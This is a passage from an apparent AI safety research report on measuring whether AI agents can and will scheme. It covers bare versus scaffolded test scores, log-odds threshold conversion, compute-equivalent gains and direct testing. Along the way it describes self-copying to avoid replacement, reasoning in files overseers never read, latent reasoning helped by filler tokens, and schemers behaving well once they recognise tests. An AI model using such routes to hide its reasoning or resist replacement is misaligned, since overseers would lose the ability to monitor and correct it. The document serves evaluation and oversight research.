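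For each missing aid, the tester can ask what stops the agent from getting it. An instruction not to use the internet stops only an agent that obeys it, and a schemer might not. The absence of any network connection is much stronger evidence that the agent can't get online. In cases between these two, the tester can treat getting the aid as another step in the scenario and measure whether the model can do it. If the agent gets a connection in 30% of attempts and completes the scheme in 80% of the attempts that have one, its chance of succeeding this way is 24%.

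An argument based on the bare score can fail if the agent has somewhere to write that overseers don't read. If it can create a file they never open, for example, it can do its scheming reasoning there, and the hidden step in the third case then uses augmented rather than bare ability. Overseers who read only the official chain of thought would not know this had happened.

Simulated tests may miss such routes. In *SchemeArena*, GPT-4o generates the results of the agents' tool calls from descriptions of the tools. Every agent uses the same simulator, which makes results comparable across models. But the simulation won't include an overlooked shared folder on a company's network unless GPT-4o invents it. To find out what an agent can reach, testers need to copy the real system or at least inspect it closely.

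Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any proposal to increase a system's affordances. The same rule would suit a matched test, because its result holds only for the aids available during testing. If a developer gives a chatbot a search tool, it can no longer rely on the bare score on which it based the chatbot's approval, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Does behaviour carry over as well as ability?

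Balesni and colleagues' second factor, whether a model that can scheme will do so, raises a separate problem from measuring what the model can do. Testers who find that a model gives harmless answers in a chat might assume that it would behave just as well inside an agent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this assumption is probably wrong. They criticise tests that briefly describe a situation and ask the model to judge an action or say what it would do. For good behaviour on such a test to carry over to an agent in the real situation, it would have to persist despite four differences: the agent receives different inputs, has many more possible actions, gets feedback over a long series of steps, and processes information with the help of notes and prompts from its scaffold.

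One example compares a questionnaire and an agent test for a model that is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that it will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it will. In the agent test, it sees a workspace containing lunch plans, a fire safety policy, gossip about a competitor, and an email congratulating the team on a new version. Nothing there states that the email concerns the agent's own replacement or that it could copy itself. To do so, the agent would need enough self-knowledge and self-reasoning to notice both facts, as well as a willingness to act. A harmless answer to the questionnaire is weak evidence about what the agent would do if it did notice.

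Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried out the same requests when acting as agents. They also cite a study in which standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. They describe this evidence as preliminary and the general question as still open.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) seems at first to contradict them. Gringras gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same questions directly and in three scaffolds. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, inappropriate refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gringras collected 62,808 records and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

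| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can reason and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

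The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, but most of the questions were multiple-choice, and the calls that answered the separate parts usually left out the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The missing options probably explain part of the drop, though restoring them also changed the prompts in other ways.

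A separate experiment compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions, including some on general knowledge. Its scaffold sent the whole question to three calls and combined their answers. In multiple-choice form, five models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without this scaffold. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. The format made a much larger difference, with open-ended questions raising the score for resisting sycophancy by 19.6 points and the score for avoiding bias by 4.8. Some of this difference may come from the grading, because software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another model judged the open-ended ones.

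These results don't settle the disagreement, because the models in Gringras's scaffolds were still answering questionnaires. They had no outside tools, no lasting memory and nothing at stake, and they called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. The study gives good evidence that a simple scaffold barely changes the average answer if it leaves the question intact. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are mainly concerned with what happens when a model can act in a situation instead of answering a question about it. Gringras also didn't test scheming, and says it is unclear whether tests of scheming would be equally sensitive to format.

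The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Two models that moved this far in opposite directions could give an average close to zero, and a developer that deployed either one would learn nothing useful from it. (Claude Opus 4.6 also helped to build the software for the study, but map-reduce still lowered the overall score when Gringras left that model out.)

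A scaffold's instructions can affect a model's results more than the number of calls it makes. On 300 of the bias questions, Gringras compared chains of four calls whose instructions ranged from a neutral review to an aggressive search for bias. The neutral chain changed each model's accuracy by less than 4 points. The aggressive one lowered accuracy for all six models, by as much as 22 points, mostly on questions whose answer was stated in the text. Models became more likely to answer that they couldn't tell. A scaffold that repeatedly warned an agent about deception might similarly change its behaviour in a scheming test without changing what the agent can do.

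This makes behaviour harder to judge than ability. If a tester isn't sure which aids an agent will have, the highest ability score is at least the cautious choice. No set-up is the cautious choice for behaviour, because the same scaffold can make one model look safer and another more dangerous. Even the worst behaviour from any set-up could understate the risk, because a schemer that recognised the tests could behave well in all of them. The tester has to measure behaviour in the set-up that the developer plans to use, with realistic opportunities to misbehave.

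Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking such a test by training some models to have a known dangerous tendency, placing them in several scaffolds and situations, and seeing how often the test detects them. If it misses most of them, good results from an ordinary model would offer little reassurance. Even a test that detects them might miss a model that developed its goals by itself.

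## How far should a sufficiency threshold move?

Suppose a developer has worked out that a scheme requires an agent to complete half of a set of self-reasoning tasks when it can reason in writing, run commands and keep notes. The sufficiency threshold for the augmented system is then 50%. If the developer has only a bare score, measured without these augmentations, it needs to know which bare score corresponds to that 50%. This depends on how much the augmentations add. The unit used to express the gain also matters, because testers usually measure a gain at one level of performance and apply it at another.

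### Points, ratios and log-odds

Percentage points are the simplest unit, but they ignore how little room is left near 100%. Ratios have the same problem, since a multiplier of 1.4 would turn 80% into 112%. The largest possible ratio is 1.25 for a model that starts at 80% and 1.05 for one that starts at 95%. Small ratios near 100% can also matter a great deal. A rise from 98% to 99% is a ratio of only 1.01, but it halves the failure rate. In a scheme with 100 independent steps that must all succeed, it raises the chance of success from 13% to 37%.

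*Log-odds* avoid both problems. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds of a score *p* are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as *p* approaches 100%. An augmentation that adds *d* to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^*d* whatever the starting score, and the resulting score stays below 100%.

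Which gains look large can depend on whether they are measured in points or as ratios. McFadyen and colleagues report the benefit of resubmitting answers both ways, so readers can calculate the approximate scores before and after. The last row of the table is invented.

| Gain | Approximate rise | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resubmitting on HealthBench | 35% to 50% | 14.2 | 1.40 | 0.6 |
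| Resubmitting on SWE-Bench Pro | 53% to 68% | 14.4 | 1.27 | 0.6 |
| Invented example | 90% to 95% | 5 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

The invented gain is the smallest in points and as a ratio, but the largest in log-odds.

Log-odds can also show how much of the difference between models' gains comes from the ceiling at 100%. The theory-of-mind scaffolds that Qian and colleagues studied raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26 points and the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash's by 11, or about 1.1 and 0.75 in log-odds. The stronger model still gained less, but much of the difference in points came from its higher starting score.

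Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, faced the same difficulty when comparing how much models gained from seeing a competition mathematics problem five times before having to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 30.2% to 35.3%. Opus gained more in percentage points and Sonnet gained more as a ratio, but their gains in log-odds are almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.23.

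Greenblatt's solution was to count doublings of the 50% time horizon. For models capable enough to benefit, repeating the problem added a roughly constant 0.4 doublings, making the horizon about 1.3 times as long. Doublings are closely related to log-odds. In the curve Ward and colleagues fitted, *k* extra doublings add *b* × *k* to the log-odds of success on every question if the slope *b* stays the same.

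### Converting the threshold

If an augmentation adds *d* to the log-odds, the conversion is

logit(bare threshold) = logit(augmented threshold) − *d*

There is no good measurement of *d* for a scheming precursor, so filler tokens can serve as a stand-in. In Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions from 46% to 60%. The log-odds rose from −0.16 to 0.41, so *d* is about 0.57. A threshold of 50% has log-odds of 0, and subtracting 0.57 gives

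bare threshold = 1 / (1 + e^0.57) = 36%

A model that scores above 36% without the augmentation should therefore score above 50% with it. On three-hop questions, filler raised the same model's score from 18% to 34%, which makes *d* about 0.85 and moves the 50% threshold to 30%.

If the augmented threshold is 90%, as in the earlier example of a model that has to tell tests from ordinary use, the two bare thresholds are 84% and 79%. A tester who instead divided 90% by the ratios of the same two gains (1.30 and 1.89) would get 69% and 48%, and would treat many more models as dangerous.

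The formula needs an adjustment when a model can guess. On a yes-or-no test, an augmented threshold of 60% and a *d* of 0.57 would give a bare threshold of 46%, which is worse than guessing. The tester should instead apply the formula to how far the threshold lies between chance and a perfect score. A threshold of 60% is 20% of the way from 50% to 100%. The formula lowers that 20% to 12%, which corresponds to a bare threshold of 56%.

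A test score is also an average over questions of different difficulty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance on half the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, for an average of 50%. An augmentation that adds 1 to the log-odds on every question raises this average only to 55%, which looks like a *d* of 0.2. If the model had a 50% chance on every question, the same augmentation would raise its score to 73%. A *d* from one test may therefore be wrong for another, even if the augmentation adds the same amount to the log-odds on every question.

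A bare score cannot be converted when it is essentially zero, as it was for Mishra and Mishra's agents without memory. On tasks like these, the bare score doesn't show what the model can do with its notes.

### The shift varies within one model

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) measured how filler affected the performance of the open model DeepSeek V3 on four kinds of task. The table combines their results with Greenblatt's. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

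| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler | Ratio | *d* | A 50% threshold becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Two-hop questions | 46% | 60% | 1.30 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Three-hop questions | 18% | 34% | 1.89 | 0.85 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Add two recalled numbers | 86.7% | 89.0% | 1.03 | 0.22 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Two-hop questions | 17% | 31% | 1.82 | 0.79 | 31% |
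| Claude Opus 4 | Three-hop questions | 5% | 7% | 1.40 | 0.36 | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Add a given number to a recalled one | 54% | 72% | 1.33 | 0.78 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Add two recalled numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% | 1.14 | 0.17 | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Name the last letter of a recalled word | 61% | 70% | 1.15 | 0.40 | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Solve a chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 1.96 | 1.24 | 22% |

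No constant multiplier fits any of these models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the ratio ranges from 1.03 to 1.89. A constant *d* doesn't fit either, since for DeepSeek V3 the same 50% threshold would move to anywhere between 22% and 46%. Brauer and colleagues used at least 637 examples for each task, so chance can't explain a spread that wide.

Harder tasks don't reliably show a larger shift. Gemini gained more on three-hop than two-hop questions, while Opus 4 gained less, though its rise from 5% to 7% is too small to give a precise *d*.

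The details of an augmentation can matter as much as the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested different kinds of filler on the open model Qwen3-235B. The model reached 90.6% on multiplication with ten worked examples. Fibonacci numbers improved its accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. A scaffold has many more details than a list of filler words, so its *d* probably depends on them at least as much.

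The safest approach is to measure *d* on the precursor test itself, using the augmentations in the scenario. A tester who has done this already knows that model's augmented score, so the conversion is useful mainly for other models that have taken only the bare test.

Greenblatt's data give some support for carrying *d* over in this way. On the competition problems, repeating the question gives a *d* between 0.18 and 0.24 for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. But on generated arithmetic problems, repetition lowered GPT-5.1's score from 15.7% to 13.5% and raised GPT-5.2's from 25.0% to 33.3%. A tester who measured the effect on GPT-5.1 and applied it to GPT-5.2 would have moved the threshold in the wrong direction. Testers therefore need to measure *d* again on at least one model from each new generation.

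### Gains measured in training compute

Another way to compare gains is to ask how much extra training would have had the same effect. In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the *compute-equivalent gain*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
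2. Measure the performance of an equally trained model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would reach this higher performance without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 55% with a search tool. If a model trained with five times as much compute scores 55% without the tool, the search tool has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to published results and ran no experiments. Their estimates were often only lower bounds, taken from cases in which a small enhanced model beat a larger plain one. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on mathematical and factual questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least 20. Toolformer's translation tool made no significant difference on translation, so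 the gain there was about 1.

Most enhancements in their survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Epoch AI's summary, published under the same title, gives a range of 5 to 20 for some enhancements, at less than 1% of the original training cost. The survey also covered fine-tuning, which isn't an augmentation.

The figures have serious limits. With Google's PaLM models, chain-of-thought prompting had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. But the largest PaLM model was undertrained for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the prompting look more useful. With a different family of models, Davidson and colleagues found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the estimated gain was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

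Researchers also tend to publish results on tasks that suit their method, and a gain at one model size may not hold at another. For many agent tasks, no amount of training would let a model succeed without tools, so there is no *C′* to estimate. This is the same problem as converting from a bare score of zero, and it affects the tasks that most resemble scheming.

Even a reliable compute-equivalent gain wouldn't be enough to move a threshold, because the threshold is a test score. The tester also needs to know how quickly that score rises with training. If every tenfold increase in compute adds *s* to the log-odds, then

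*d* = *s* × log₁₀(compute-equivalent gain)

With an invented *s* of 1, a gain of 5 lowers a 50% threshold to 33%, and a gain of 20 lowers it to 21%. With an *s* of 0.3, the same gains lower it only to 45% and 40%.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they treat chain of thought as something a user adds to a finished model, and developers have since trained models to reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1, the first of these models, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, but estimates ranged from 1 to 100.

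Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 was 3.5 with reasoning training added. About half of the gain seemed to come from the training and half from thinking longer when answering. The two parts multiply, so if the total gain is tenfold, each part contributes a factor of about 3.2.

Only the effect of the longer thinking belongs in *d*. The training changed the model's weights, and its benefit remains when thinking is switched off, so it raises the scores both with and without extended thinking. This separation is rough because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so its score in that mode wasn't a true baseline.

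Applying the 2023 figure for chain of thought to a current model's ordinary score would count written reasoning twice, since that score already includes it. The gain for a particular precursor could also be zero, since about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

### Augmentations that don't exist yet

People will keep finding better ways to use a model after it has been tested, so Davidson and colleagues recommend treating measured ability as a lower bound and introducing protective measures before it reaches the level considered dangerous. A developer could do this by lowering the success rate that counts as a pass. They add that a smaller buffer may be enough if the developer monitors how people use the model and can stop risky enhancements.

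A developer needs a forecast to choose the size of the buffer. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to extend the compute-equivalent figures into a trend. They adjusted each figure to fit an imagined average task and guessed how well the techniques would combine. For instance, they gave web browsing a gain of 8 and another retrieval method a gain of 2. Because the two overlap, they raised the smaller gain to the power of 0.2, for a combined gain of 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9.

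They combined the totals for five categories of technique in a similar way, with an exponent of 0.6 for the second-largest total and progressively smaller exponents for the rest. The fitted trend rose tenfold each year.

The forecast depends heavily on these guesses. The latest category totals combine to a gain of about 45,000 with an exponent of 0.6, but only about 1,200 with an exponent of 0.3. Lifland and colleagues warn that their work contains a lot of poorly justified guesswork, and their main conclusion is that forecasters need new experiments. A gain of about the predicted size arrived later in 2024 with o1, but it came in a newly trained model and didn't improve existing models.

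A developer can still build a margin into the conversion by letting the expected gain grow until the next test:

logit(bare threshold) = logit(augmented threshold) − (*d* + *r* × *t*)

Here *r* is the expected growth in log-odds per year and *t* is the time in years until the next test. For example, if new augmentations are worth a tenfold increase in training compute each year, and such an increase adds 0.6 to the log-odds, then *r* is 0.6. The table starts from a *d* of 0.57 and a scenario that requires an augmented score of 50%.

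| Time until the next test | Bare threshold today | Augmented threshold today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 50% |
| 6 months | 30% | 43% |
| 12 months | 24% | 35% |

The last column applies to a developer that tests the augmented system directly. Such a developer doesn't need *d*, but still needs a margin for improvements made before the next test. Testing twice as often allows a smaller margin, so any policy that sets a threshold should also specify the interval between tests.

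Real progress is unlikely to be this smooth. One new scaffold could bring a year's expected gain in a week, so a developer should also test again whenever a major new method appears. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the model in response to a later test, so its margin would have to cover improvements for as long as people might use the model.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

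Underestimating *d* can make a developer miss a danger, and overestimating it can cause a false alarm. Suppose the scenario requires an augmented score of 50% and a model has a bare score of 33%. A developer that assumes a *d* of 0.57 sets the bare threshold at 36% and clears the model. If the true *d* is 0.85, the model's augmented score is 54%, above the required 50%. A developer that assumes a *d* of 0.85 sets the bare threshold at 30% and flags the model. If the true *d* is 0.57, the augmented score is only 46%.

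Which error to risk depends on what each would cost. If *P* is the probability that the model can carry out the scheme, raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when

*P* × cost of a missed danger > (1 − *P*) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed danger would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should raise the alarm whenever *P* is above 1/21, or about 5%. This is a reason to choose a *d* from the upper end of the plausible range.

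A threshold can also be too low. If every new model exceeds it, it no longer helps the developer decide which ones need closer attention, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously.

The developer can also discover a false alarm more easily than a wrongly cleared model. A false alarm should lead to a fuller test, which may show that the model falls short of the requirement, while a wrongly cleared model may get no further testing. A converted threshold therefore works better as a trigger for testing the augmented system than as a final verdict.

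### Testing the augmented system directly

A direct test gives the model the aids it would have in the scenario and compares the result with the original threshold. It replaces an estimate of *d* with a measurement and includes any interference between the scaffold's components. It is clearly the better method for deployment decisions.

The main drawback of a direct test is the number of tokens it can use. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 15 billion tokens for one model in one feedback condition, across five runs of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Five runs of a bare test with 100 questions, at 300 tokens each, need 150,000. A direct test also still depends on the tester's choice of scaffold and budget.

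Testers can partly solve the budget problem by reporting a curve instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report performance as a function of the computation used, describe the rest of the procedure, and compare generations of models at the same budgets. The developer can then read off the score at the budget its scenario allows. The low end of the curve applies to an agent that can use little computation, and the high end to one that can run for days.

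The slope at the end of the curve shows whether the tested budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure it as

slope = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

Suppose an agent scores 47% with 5 million tokens and 50% with 10 million. That is a slope of about 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 point as levelling off, so this agent is still improving.

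A safety argument has to consider the height of a performance curve as well as its slope, because curves can flatten for different reasons. In a simulated network attack with 32 stages and a limit of 100 million tokens, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the stages.

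A curve also lets the developer account for falling token prices. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an agent on the same budget can work ten times as long, and the developer can read its new score further along the curve. A better scaffold would change the curve itself, so the developer still needs a margin for scaffold improvements.

### Where bare scores remain useful

Bare tests take few enough resources that a developer can run them on every version of a model during training. A sudden rise in scores can then trigger a full test. The developer can set this trigger using the largest plausible *d*. For example, based on the DeepSeek V3 results, the trigger would be 22% for an augmented threshold of 50%. This works only for precursors on which models get some questions right without aids.

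Bare scores also help compare models, because there is no scaffold that might suit one model better than another. The tester has to give every model the same prompt, including any filler, and leave out models that always reason. The comparison shows which model can do more without aids, but the ranking may change when aids are added.

When a scenario requires reasoning that never appears in text, the threshold is already a bare score and needs no conversion. Filler still matters, because a model may be able to produce its own. Brauer and colleagues suppressed written reasoning in Kimi K2.5, an open reasoning model, showed it examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. The model wrote the filler itself in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the chains of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

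Overseers may eventually be able to read some of this reasoning too. Brauer and colleagues translated the numbers inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 into likely words and gave the lists to another model to interpret. With the best interpreter, this recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values, such as the two recalled numbers in an addition. A developer that could reliably do the same for scheming might be able to accept a higher bare score. But so far the method has worked on short tasks with a definite value to look for, and a plan to evade an overseer may not contain such a value.
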